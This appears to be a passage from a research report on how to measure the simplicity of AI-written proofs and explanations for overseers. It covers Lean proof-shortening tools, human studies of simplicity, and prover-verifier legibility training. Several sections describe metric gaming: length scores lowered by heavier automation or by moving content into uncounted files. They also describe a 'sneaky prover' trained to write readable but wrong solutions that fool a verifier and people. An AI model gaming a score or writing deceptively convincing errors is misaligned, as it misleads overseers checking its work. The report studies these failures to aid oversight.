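Some tools shorten proofs without a language model. The prover in *NanoProof* (2026) removes one tactic at a time from a finished proof and checks in Lean whether the rest still works. After each successful removal it starts again, since one removal can make another possible. A tool in *AXLE* (2026) also deletes intermediate claims that the proof never uses. But deletion can't replace forty lines of algebra with one lemma from mathlib. A system has to propose new text to do that, and researchers mostly use language models for this.

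AI-written proofs often contain unnecessary material because of how developers train provers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, a pointless step doesn't lower it. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Seed-Prover, an AI prover whose Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary language.

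### ProofOptimizer

Gu and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to shorten Lean proofs. They measure a proof's length by counting its tokens with a tokenizer for Lean. The count ignores comments and line breaks, and a long name counts no more than a short one, so reformatting a proof or renaming its hypotheses doesn't lower the count.

There was no large collection of long and short versions of the same proofs to train on. The researchers therefore had a model outline solutions to competition problems in Lean, and they turned each step into a small theorem. They dropped the trivial theorems, and an AI prover called Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of the rest. The researchers used these proofs as the starting data for two kinds of training.

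The first kind, expert iteration, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes four new versions of each proof.
2. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the program keeps the shortest valid version, or the original if no valid version is shorter.
3. The researchers train the model on pairs of old and new proofs, but only where the new one is at most 80% as long as the old one. This teaches it to look for substantial savings.
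4. The next round starts from the shortened proofs.

The second kind is reinforcement learning with a reward for shortening. If x is the old proof, y is the new one and |x| is the length of x, then

```
reward = (|x| − |y|) / |x|    if y is valid and no longer than x
reward = 0                    otherwise
```

Shortening a proof from 200 tokens to 150 earns a reward of 0.25. (Gu and colleagues print the first line with the opposite sign, which must be a misprint, since it would penalise every success.) The model attempts each proof eight times, and training favours the attempts that earn more than the average.

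The experiments measure min@k, the length of the shortest valid version after k attempts, and red@k, the percentage reduction from the original length. Suppose the original proof has 200 tokens and three attempts produce a valid proof of 150 tokens, an invalid one of 60 and a valid one of 120. The invalid attempt counts as 200 tokens, the length of the original, so min@3 is 120 and red@3 is 40%.

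The researchers tested the model on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, 194 from miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and 75 from PutnamBench, which has harder problems from an undergraduate competition. These are the average reductions after one attempt and after 32:

| | miniF2F, 1 / 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 / 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% / 57% | 6% / 18% |
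| The 7-billion model before training to shorten | 18% / 56% | 4% / 21% |
| After expert iteration | 49% / 72% | 8% / 26% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 64% / 71% | 15% / 21% |
| After reinforcement learning on the test proofs themselves | 73% / 73% | 24% / 24% |

Reinforcement learning makes the first attempt at shortening a proof much better, but it also makes the attempts more alike, so 31 more add little. An overseer can legitimately train on the test proofs, even though this would normally invalidate a test, because the aim is to shorten these particular proofs and Lean checks every result.

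Repeated shortening worked best, with each round starting from the shortest proof so far. After eight rounds, or 2,432 attempts per proof, the average reduction was 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. The *ProofOptimizer* project page gives these figures as "up to 87%" and 57%, but they are averages. In one extreme case, a PutnamBench proof shrank by 93%, from 1,097 tokens to 76.

Each proof has equal weight in these averages, whatever its length. The mean length of the PutnamBench proofs fell from 1,468 tokens to 811, which is only 45%, because the longest proofs shrank least. The same difficulty appeared with Seed-Prover's proofs of four IMO problems, where the researchers made about ten times as many attempts:

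| IMO 2025 problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 44% |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 52% |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50% |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 54% |

With as many tokens per line as the original, the new proof of the first problem would still be about 2,400 lines long. That is half the original length, but hardly anyone would read it to understand the argument.

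Gu and colleagues also had Goedel-Prover-V2 repair the attempts that Lean had rejected. Of 2,840 successful repairs on miniF2F, only 137 were shorter than the best version the model had already found, even after unused tactics were removed.

If an overseer has two proofs of the same theorem, comparing them after simplification may be more informative than comparing the originals. Suppose simplification cuts proof A from 1,000 tokens to 400 and proof B from 700 to 500. B looked simpler at first, but only because much of A's length was unnecessary. For a fair comparison, the overseer should allow the same number of simplification attempts for each proof.

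### How much of the length is waste

*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) presents a simplifier that works without a language model and records every change. It tries to replace each tactic that completes part of the proof with a shorter one from a fixed menu of 15. It also merges near-duplicate claims and deletes claims and tactics that do nothing. A filter generally stops it from using general automation to replace a step in which the proof's author named a particular lemma.

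The share of tokens it could remove in one pass varied enormously:

| Source of the proofs | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 19 PutnamBench proofs | 6.1% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Putnam 2025 | 2.6% |
| AxiomProver, Putnam 2025 | 1.3% |
| Aristotle, IMO 2025 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Mathlib, mostly human authors | 0.27% |

About 52% of the accepted changes deleted material the proof didn't need, 48% replaced a tactic, and less than 1% merged claims. Deleting an unused claim is the most convincing kind of simplification because the reader loses nothing. But some AI provers leave little obvious waste to delete. Gu and colleagues took their miniF2F and PutnamBench proofs from the prover that left the most, so other provers' proofs may well shrink by less than 87% or 57%.

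Bourigault also ran the program on its own output until nothing changed, which raised the saving on miniF2F from 19.7% to 27.5%. On a sample of 99 of these proofs, running the program repeatedly saved 29.8%. With 16 attempts per proof, a language model that rewrote whole proofs saved 12.5%, or 16.4% after training on the program's results. On PutnamBench, however, alternating the program with a language model saved 20.3%, compared with 16.1% for the program alone.

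These language models had 7 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger ones. Bourigault's percentages can't be compared with those of Gu and colleagues, because Bourigault's are shares of the total number of tokens in a collection and the proofs come from different samples. The comparison with the language models does show that an overseer should try a simple program repeatedly before crediting a language model with shortening the proofs.

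Bourigault measured length and compliance with the filter, and makes no claim that the new proofs are easier for people to read.

### Shorter proofs that take Lean longer

Shortening a proof usually makes it faster to check, as expected if it removes useless steps. When Gu and colleagues had a model shorten proofs, 50 of the 75 from PutnamBench and 114 of the 194 from miniF2F became more than 10% faster to check. Some became much slower, typically because the model had replaced an efficient method with a short command that tries every case. When the researchers selected versions by Lean's count of computing effort instead of by length, none of the miniF2F proofs needed more effort than before, and these proofs were only slightly longer than the shortest versions.

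*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this conflict. It uses a general language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in most tests, with a library of 9,237 rewriting strategies that another model extracted from 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs. Each entry describes when a strategy applies, how to carry it out and how much time it typically saves Lean. For each proof, the system retrieves strategies that seem relevant, plans a series of changes, makes them one at a time, and uses Lean's error messages to fix those that fail.

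Lean Refactor started from the same proofs as Gu and colleagues and achieved average reductions of 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench. The two sets of results are not a controlled comparison, because the systems use very different models and amounts of computing. Without its library of strategies, Lean Refactor still achieved reductions of 83.4% and 62.0%, so the strategies account for only part of the result. On proofs from four research projects, the reductions ranged from 20% to 34%.

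Lu and colleagues then measured how long Lean takes to run the tactics and check the result, leaving out the time for loading libraries:

| | Average change, miniF2F | Seconds saved per proof, miniF2F | Average change, PutnamBench | Seconds saved per proof, PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer | 13% slower | 0.97 | 21% faster | 8.16 |
| Lean Refactor, choosing strategies by relevance only | 104% slower | 1.46 | 37% faster | 8.97 |
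| Lean Refactor, favouring strategies that save time | 30% faster | 3.14 | 43% faster | 10.01 |

A set of proofs can take less time in total even when the average percentage change is an increase. Suppose one proof goes from 10 seconds to 5 and another from 0.5 seconds to 2. The first takes 50% less time and the second 300% more, an average increase of 125%, but the total falls from 10.5 seconds to 7. On miniF2F, a few proofs like the second produced the 104% figure.

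*Lean Pool* (2026) reports a similar conflict for an archive of formal mathematics. After contributors shortened its proofs, building the entire archive used less memory but took longer.

An example from Lu and colleagues shows how a few tokens can start a huge amount of work. It is a miniF2F problem with the label `amc12_2001_p21`, given here with new variable names. The task is to prove that w − z = 10 if w, x, y and z are whole numbers, none of them negative, and

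```
wxyz = 8! = 40,320
wx + w + x = 524
xy + x + y = 146
yz + y + z = 104
```

The short proof has four lines:

```
  norm_num [Nat.factorial] at h
  have bound : x ≤ 525 := by nlinarith
  interval_cases x <;> simp_all
  <;> nlinarith
```

The first line calculates 8!, and the second proves that x is at most 525. The third tries every value of x from 0 to 525 and simplifies the equations in each case. The fourth searches automatically for a proof in each remaining case. Lean accepts the result, but a reader learns only that the search succeeded.

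The other proof has more than 130 lines. It adds 1 to both sides of the last three equations, which lets it factor them:

```
(w + 1)(x + 1) = 525
(x + 1)(y + 1) = 147
(y + 1)(z + 1) = 105
```

From here, a person can finish by hand. x + 1 divides both 525 and 147, and y + 1 divides both 147 and 105, so each of them divides 21. Their product is 147, so one is 7 and the other is 21. If x + 1 is 7, then w, x, y and z are 74, 6, 20 and 4, whose product is 35,520 instead of the required 40,320. If x + 1 is 21, they are 24, 20, 6 and 14, whose product is 40,320, so w − z = 24 − 14 = 10.

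Lean processes the 130-line proof more than 20 times faster than the short one, a four-line search. The long proof also contains the idea that makes the problem easy, though most of its lines are routine arithmetic that a human reader would skip. The short proof ranks far ahead by token count, and still would if the long proof were 80% shorter.

### How a length score can fall while the proof gets no easier

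The four-line proof has a low score because it uses heavier automation. Language models can learn to do this even from examples chosen to avoid it. Bourigault trained an editor on changes that passed the filter against general automation, then let it edit AxiomProver's proofs. Of the 753 changes it made with tactics from the menu, 526 failed the filter, often because they replaced an explicit step with automation. When Bourigault allowed only changes that passed the filter, the total saving on these proofs fell from 3.65% to 2.38%.

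Another way to lower the token count is to move content to a place that isn't counted. Lu and colleagues' published token counter, which they took from ProofOptimizer, starts counting where the theorem's statement ends. It leaves out definitions, helper lemmas and imported files because they come before that point. A one-line proof that calls a 3,000-line file, as in the earlier example, would therefore still count as short.

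A system can also lower the score by removing intermediate claims. The three factored equations in the long proof above add to the token count, so a system improves its score by avoiding them. It can also save a few tokens by merging the single-use claims Aryal counted with the steps that use them, whether or not the separate claims help a reader.

These problems have led some researchers to score more than length. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three separate goals:

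- to reduce the number of tactics
- to reduce the number of different lemmas the proof names
- to increase the number of substantial intermediate claims, which they call modularity

The model learns from pairs of its own attempts, with Lean and the chosen score determining which of the two is better. It also receives extra information about each proof, including what remains to be proved after each tactic and a summary in ordinary language. The researchers tested it on human-written proofs from mathlib and several research projects, and kept the best of 16 attempts. The table gives the average change per theorem:

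| | Tactics removed | Named lemmas removed | Intermediate claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion model before training | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| ImProver 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| ImProver, an earlier system that uses GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| The same GPT-5 with ImProver 2's extra information | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

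ImProver 2 does well for its size, but GPT-5 beats it on all three scores when given the same information. All the changes are small. ImProver 2 removed about one tactic for every three theorems, and found a valid proof with fewer tactics for only about one theorem in eight. It removed almost none from mathlib's proofs, which fits Bourigault's finding that these proofs contain very little waste.

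The three goals can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the system was optimizing for modularity and expanded a short one-line proof to about ten lines with two named claims. The original is clearly simpler by number of tactics. It may also be better for a reader, because one of the new claims mostly restates a lemma that the original used directly.

Ahuja and colleagues warn that their metrics are "proxies rather than reviewer-validated measures of subjective proof quality". They did not ask Lean library maintainers which versions they prefer. They also note that a proof can use many facts without naming them, because tactics such as `simp` find lemmas automatically.

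Lu and colleagues report that after shortening, the number of outside statements a proof relied on fell in 64% of the PutnamBench proofs and rose in 15%. They take this as evidence of genuine logical simplification. It is some evidence that the system isn't just calling more specialised lemmas. But if automation replaced the named lemmas (the four-line proof above names none), the count could fall without the argument getting any simpler.

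*Proof-Refactor*, by Fu, Liu and colleagues, aims for proofs that people can read, maintain and reuse, rather than proofs that score well on length. The system extracts fragments of a generated proof, designs and proves helper lemmas for them, and then rebuilds the original proof using those lemmas. Goals like these are easier to put into instructions than into a formula. For example, the simplifying agent in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) is instructed to write clear, general proofs in mathlib's style without changing what they prove. Lean can enforce the last condition, but clarity has to be judged some other way.

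### Proofs in ordinary language

No program checks proofs in ordinary language as strictly as Lean checks formal ones, so a rewritten version may contain a new error. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares only proofs that pass a correctness filter. Its benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 competition problems with known final answers. The filter uses a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check a solution's answer and then whether each step follows. The researchers compared the filter's verdicts on 200 solutions with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and settled disagreements by hand. The filter was right in 93.5% of cases.

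The filter is necessary because models that can't solve a problem often write proofs that look elegant but are wrong. Without the filter, weaker models would get credit for proofs that are simple because they leave out the hard part.

To score conciseness, Petrov and colleagues ask a strong language model to shorten a proof as much as possible without changing its logic. The score for a proof p is

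```
C(p) = words in the original / words in the shortened version
```

A ratio near 1 means there was little to cut. If the ratios for two proofs of the same problem differ by more than 10%, the proof with the lower ratio counts as more concise. Otherwise, the two are tied. The researchers found that the results depend little on which model does the shortening.

This ratio measures padding rather than length. Suppose one proof shrinks from 900 words to 750, and another from 300 to 150. The ratios are 1.2 and 2, so the first proof counts as more concise, although it is three times as long. An overseer who wants a short proof should choose the second, preferably in its 150-word version.

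The other two scores for single proofs come from GPT-OSS-120B, which compares two correct solutions to the same problem. For computational ease, it picks the one with less heavy algebra, enumeration and case checking. For cognitive simplicity, it picks the one that is easier to follow, with more accessible techniques and fewer non-obvious connections. The two scores can favor different proofs. For example, trying 526 values of x takes no insight but a lot of calculation, while factoring the equations takes one idea and very little calculation.

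DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, with the least heavy computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least concise, with solutions on average 3.5 times as wordy as necessary. Most of the scores correlated only weakly with accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B scored better than its low accuracy would suggest, while GLM-5 was reasonably accurate but scored low on most measures. An overseer therefore can't assume that the most accurate model will also write the simplest proof.

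Petrov and colleagues could steer all three scores by prompting for a different kind of proof, though each model largely kept its own style. The models often solved moderately fewer problems correctly when prompted this way. A failed attempt to simplify a Lean proof only wastes computing time, because Lean checks the result, but when a proof is in ordinary language, the overseer also has to notice that the simpler version is wrong. It is probably safer to ask for a correct proof first, then a simpler one, and to keep the original for comparison.

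A language model used as the judge may also be biased. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier research in which such judges often agreed closely with human evaluators but systematically tended to favour longer answers, their own answers, and answers in a particular position in the comparison. A preference for length is especially a problem when the question is which proof is simpler. The conciseness score largely avoids it, because the model only shortens the text and a program counts the words. The other two scores depend on the model's opinion of the complete proofs, so length could influence them.

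This bias is hard to separate from good judgement, since a longer proof that spells out its steps can be easier to follow. An overseer can test a judge by padding a proof with sentences that repeat what it has already established, then asking the judge to compare the padded version with the original in both orders. If the judge often calls the padded version simpler, the overseer shouldn't use its verdict to choose between proofs of very different lengths.

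## What people find simple

Line counts, description lengths and language model ratings are all proxies for how simple a person would find an explanation or proof. How well they work depends on what that person is trying to do. An explanation that people like, or learn quickly, may not make its mistakes any easier to find.

### One cause or two

Psychologists have mostly studied which explanations people prefer. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctors on an alien planet. A patient has two symptoms. Disease A causes both, disease B causes only the first, and disease C causes only the second. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found A alone a more satisfying explanation than B and C together.

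This could just be good reasoning, since having one disease is more likely than having two if all three are equally common. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. For example, if 50 have A, 225 have B and 210 have C, and B and C occur independently, about 63 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is slightly more probable. Each of eight groups of 18 students saw different numbers, with odds ranging from 15 to 1 in favour of A to 10 to 1 against it. Overall, 71% chose A.

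As a group, they treated the single disease as about four times more probable, relative to the pair, than the numbers implied. The 95% confidence interval for this factor runs from 2.3 to 6. The estimate assumes that the share of students choosing an explanation matches its probability, which gives

```
odds of choosing one disease = 4 × P(one disease) / P(two diseases)
```

Here are the shares this formula predicts for five of the groups, next to what the students chose:

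| Probability of one disease : two diseases | Predicted share choosing one | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 73% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 29% | 39% |

Two diseases must be four times as probable as one before half the students choose them, according to the formula. The fit is rough because each row has only 18 people. The factor of four describes the group and may not describe any one student, because some may have done the calculation while others ignored the numbers. Most knew how to do the calculation, since 69% solved a similar problem correctly on the next page.

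The preference almost disappeared when Lombrozo did the calculation for people. In a further experiment with 48 students and a ratio of 2:3, Lombrozo also told half of them that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17% of this group chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same ratio before. The other half had to do the calculation themselves, but were asked for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of these, 46% still chose the single disease. So an overseer comparing explanations should probably ask for each one's error rate on the same test cases, since people may rely less on simplicity when they have those figures.

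Choosing a simple explanation may also change what people remember. In another experiment, 108 students watched slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative for diseases. About 7% of the aliens had disease A. In the group where two diseases were twice as probable as one, students who chose A anyway later estimated its frequency at 19% on average, but they did not overestimate the other two diseases in the same way. Those who chose two diseases estimated A's frequency at 8%. An overseer can guard against this by recording the test results before choosing an explanation and checking the record afterwards.

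### Which causes people count

Suppose a man is tired and losing weight. One explanation is that he has insomnia, which makes him tired, and a poor appetite, which makes him lose weight. Another is that he has depression, which caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but only one of them is unexplained.

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested which of these counts matters to people, again with alien diseases:

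| | Causes, shorter or longer explanation | Unexplained causes, shorter or longer explanation | Share choosing the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disease causes two others, which together cause the symptoms | 2 or 3 | 2 or 1 | 83% |
| One disease causes another, which causes the symptoms | 1 or 2 | 1 or 1 | 44% |

People seem to prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and to have no clear preference when that number is the same. If they preferred fewer causes in total, they would have chosen the shorter explanation in both cases.

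These percentages come from only 36 people, because nearly half of the original 68 failed checks on whether they had read the instructions carefully. A second experiment had 291 participants after similar exclusions. They first saw 120 aliens, to learn how often the diseases occurred together. When one disease could explain two others, people still chose the longer explanation more often than the frequencies justified, as if it had started with a probability of 69%. They showed no such bias when the longer explanation left as many causes unexplained as the shorter one.

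Measuring simplicity by word count penalises the sentence about depression, even though that sentence makes the explanation satisfying. Counting unexplained assumptions is closer to what these participants did. But an overseer couldn't have discovered this by asking them to explain their choice, because only about one in ten mentioned simplicity.

The strength of the preference also depends on what is being explained. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2017) found a stronger preference for simplicity when causes always produce their effects than when chance is involved, and a stronger one for physical systems than for social ones. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2019), a study of 544 adults, participants strongly preferred the simpler explanation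 when deciding whether one cause or two explained two independent effects. The preference was weaker when there was only one effect to explain, and it reversed under another arrangement of causes. An overseer therefore can't correct for the bias with a single factor, such as dividing by four. None of these preferences shows that the simpler explanation is more likely to be correct.

### Short rules are easier to learn

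The best evidence that description length matters to people comes from a task with right and wrong answers. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested people on pictures of amoebas that differed in features such as nucleus size. Some of the amoebas belonged to an invented species. Participants saw all the members and non-members for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. Six groups of 20 to 57 people learned 41 types of rule between them.

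Feldman measured a rule's complexity by the length of its shortest equivalent formula, which is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. The formula can use only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" has length 1, because it reduces to "large". "Large and dark, or small and light" has length 4, because no shorter formula is equivalent.

People made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas, and fewer when the species was the smaller of the two sets of amoebas. Together, these two factors explain about half of the variation in accuracy, which is strong support for a measure with no adjustable constants.

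Three features and four members give six types of rule, which psychologists had studied since 1961. People find the first type easiest, then the second, then the next three, which are about equally hard, and then the sixth. Feldman gives the lengths as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match this order exactly. But he found the formulas with heuristics, so the lengths are only upper bounds, and two of them are too high. For the third type, with features a, b and c, he gives the first of these formulas, but the second is equivalent:

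```
length 6:  (not a and not (b and c))  or  (a and not b and c)
length 4:  (not a and not c)  or  (not b and c)
```

The fourth type also has a formula of length 5. From the easiest type to the hardest, the corrected lengths are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. The match in this family is still good but no longer exact, because the second and third types now have the same length even though people find the third harder.

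The match also depends on the description language. In one version of the hardest type, an amoeba belongs to the species if it has an even number of the three features. Writing this rule with "and", "or" and "not" takes ten mentions of a feature, but a language that also has a symbol for "exactly one of these two" needs only three. In that language, the hardest type has a shorter rule than the third type, which people find much easier. So a language with only "and", "or" and "not" seems to fit human learners better than one with the extra symbol. There is no theoretical basis for choosing between two sensible description languages, but an overseer can choose the one whose lengths better predict how readers perform.

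Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended the work to categories that vary along two dimensions, including highly irregular ones, and found that MDL accounted well for how people learned them. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on Feldman's experiments, considers Feldman's result important but asks how far it applies beyond this restricted domain. Someone can learn the rules in these experiments in seconds, so an eighty-page proof is far outside that domain.

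### Rules that describe a model

Unlike the amoeba rules, explanations of AI models often introduce new terms. Lage and colleagues studied the effect of such terms in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Participants answered questions using a list of if-then rules. The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each, and how often the same terms recurred. They also varied the number of "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that can occur in several rules. They either gave a chunk its own name or wrote it out in full in each rule that used it.

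Naming a group of conditions shortens an explanation, but it gives the reader one more idea to keep in mind. Lage and colleagues expected names to save readers time overall. They found that new named concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did. Repeating a familiar five-word condition adds as much to a word count as introducing a new one, so the count probably underestimates the effort a new concept takes. For an explanation full of terms that an AI system has invented, the number of new terms may be a better guide to reading effort than the number of words.

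In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features a model used and whether participants could see how it calculated its predictions. They measured whether participants could work out what the model would predict, how far participants' own answers deviated from its predictions, and whether participants noticed its errors. Participants could more easily work out the predictions of a small model whose workings were visible, but seeing the workings did not help them catch its mistakes.

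A simple model may be easy to follow without helping people notice its mistakes. Suppose a model values a flat by multiplying its floor area by a fixed price per square metre. Anyone can repeat that calculation for a flat next to a motorway and get the same excessive price. To notice the mistake, they have to know that the motorway lowers the flat's value, and they can't learn that from the floor area or the price per square metre.

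### What mathematicians say about proofs

In *Beauty is not simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) surveyed mathematicians on how they describe proofs. The descriptions varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were "almost entirely unrelated". Mathematicians often praise proofs as elegant or beautiful, but an overseer shouldn't take this as a sign that a proof is simple.

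Experts also disagree about the same proof. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians how accurately each of twenty adjectives described one short proof from a well-known collection. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions, including intricacy. Somani's raters, who judged which of two proofs took the less standard route, were unanimous on only about two thirds of the pairs. A single expert's verdict is therefore a poor test of a simplicity measure, because even an excellent measure will contradict many experts.

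In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) asked undergraduates to rate a proof's aesthetic qualities and assessed their understanding of it in three ways. The students' own reports of how well they understood the proof were moderately associated with their aesthetic ratings. But a reader can feel they understand a proof without being able to use it or find an error in it. An overseer who wants to know whether a proof is easy to understand should therefore test readers with questions about it, as well as asking how clear they found it.

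### Solutions written for checking

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training a language model against a small model could make its solutions easier for people to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They used school-level arithmetic problems with known answers. They first trained a model with a reward only for correct answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

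Their alternative, checkability training, uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an equal number of each from earlier provers.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.
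3. The new solutions become part of the material for training the next verifier.

The training aims at two conditions:

```
completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them
soundness:    the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover
              from the same family of models wrote it
```

Neither condition holds perfectly in practice. The researchers tested the verifier only against a limited set of attacks.

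The researchers then tested the solutions on 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct, without a calculator or paper. Participants saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four people who did no better than chance. Participants judged solutions from the model rewarded only for correctness less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the original model. Their accuracy and speed improved with each round of checkability training. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the original model.

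This is good evidence that a computed score can stand in for human checkers on a particular task. The score comes from a verifier, a model whose initial training used about a thousandth of the computing resources that the prover's did. This ratio matters, because training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers aren't sure whether better settings would have solved these problems.

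The experiment covers only short school problems. Getting a feeling for a solution in 45 seconds is quite different from refereeing a proof for months. The participants also couldn't look things up or try another example, whereas an overseer usually can.

The prover trained for checkability still solved fewer problems than the one rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. They suggest that it could be smaller if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that less capable systems can check them, while keeping the solver's answer. The equilibria of their game, where neither side can gain by changing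 its strategy, correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable.

This is much like asking for a correct proof first and a simpler one afterwards. But a person may not be able to check a translation that a weak model can, so the overseer would still have to test it on people. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a legible solution, whose correctness someone can verify, from an account of the model's own reasoning, which a readable solution needn't give.

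### A solution can be easy to read and wrong

Late in the training, the sneaky prover wrote a tidy solution to a problem about two flatmates who share the cost of paint. Their rooms total 1,150 square feet, and a $50 can of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the areas correctly, explains why the number of cans has to be rounded up, and divides the cost by two. But it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four cans instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

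Every sentence is easy to follow, which may make the error harder to notice because nothing prompts the reader to stop. In a pilot study, people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over successive rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this study had design flaws. It had only ten participants, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Practice should have improved their accuracy, which makes the decline more convincing, but tiredness could still explain it.

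The same pilot tested a prover that was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. People judged its solutions no more accurately as training went on. When an AI system writes explanations to score well with an automatic judge, such as those in ProofRank, a rising score doesn't guarantee that people can check the explanations more easily.

Overall accuracy can also hide the difference between following a correct solution and catching an incorrect one. Suppose an overseer tests two styles of explanation, each on 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions:

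| | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 95 | 55 | 75% |
| Style B | 80 | 70 | 75% |

Readers will probably call style A clearer, since they rarely get stuck on correct solutions written in it. But they accept 45 incorrect solutions in style A and only 30 in style B. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, the overseer should choose style B, even though readers reject four times as many correct solutions in that style. An average clarity rating would not show how many errors of each kind readers make.

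Readers under time pressure may not check the text for errors. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write software, 12 of them from one large company. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and one shortcut they described was treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews can't show how many errors get through this way, but they suggest that a measure of simplicity should account for people who may choose not to read the code. Simpler code might make developers more likely to read it, or more willing to trust it without reading it.

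### Which measures readers support

| What the reader has to do | Measures that predict how well it goes |
|---|---|
| Work quickly | Few new concepts, for lists of rules; a small verifier's rating, for school arithmetic |
| Learn a rule and apply it accurately | Length of the shortest formula, for small rules |
| Predict what a model will do | Few features, if the reader can see how the model works |
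| Judge whether an honest attempt is correct | A small verifier's rating, for school arithmetic |
| Catch an error that a system has tried to hide | None |

The table omits the number of unexplained causes because that number predicts only which explanation people prefer. It also omits proof length because none of these experiments gave readers both a long proof and a shortened version of it.

An overseer who relies on length could test whether readers check a shorter version of a proof faster and more accurately than a longer one. They would plant one error in each version, give each reader only one version, and record how long readers take and how many find the error. If 60% find it in one version and 80% in the other, the overseer needs about 80 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a lot of expert time for a single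 proof, but it is more reasonable for an institution that receives hundreds of proofs and wants to know whether to ask for shorter ones.

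## Two AI proofs of autumn 2026 and the attempts to simplify them

In September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A specialist can read 166 pages, but the length of a single version is weak evidence of how simple a proof is, because someone may later explain the same argument in 60.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from two months later is more useful evidence because several versions of it exist. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November and said he had found it with Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Its five main theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which help mathematicians study particular kinds of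 primes, such as those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Five days later, Alpöge's colleagues released a proof of the same five theorems that was about 150 times shorter.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

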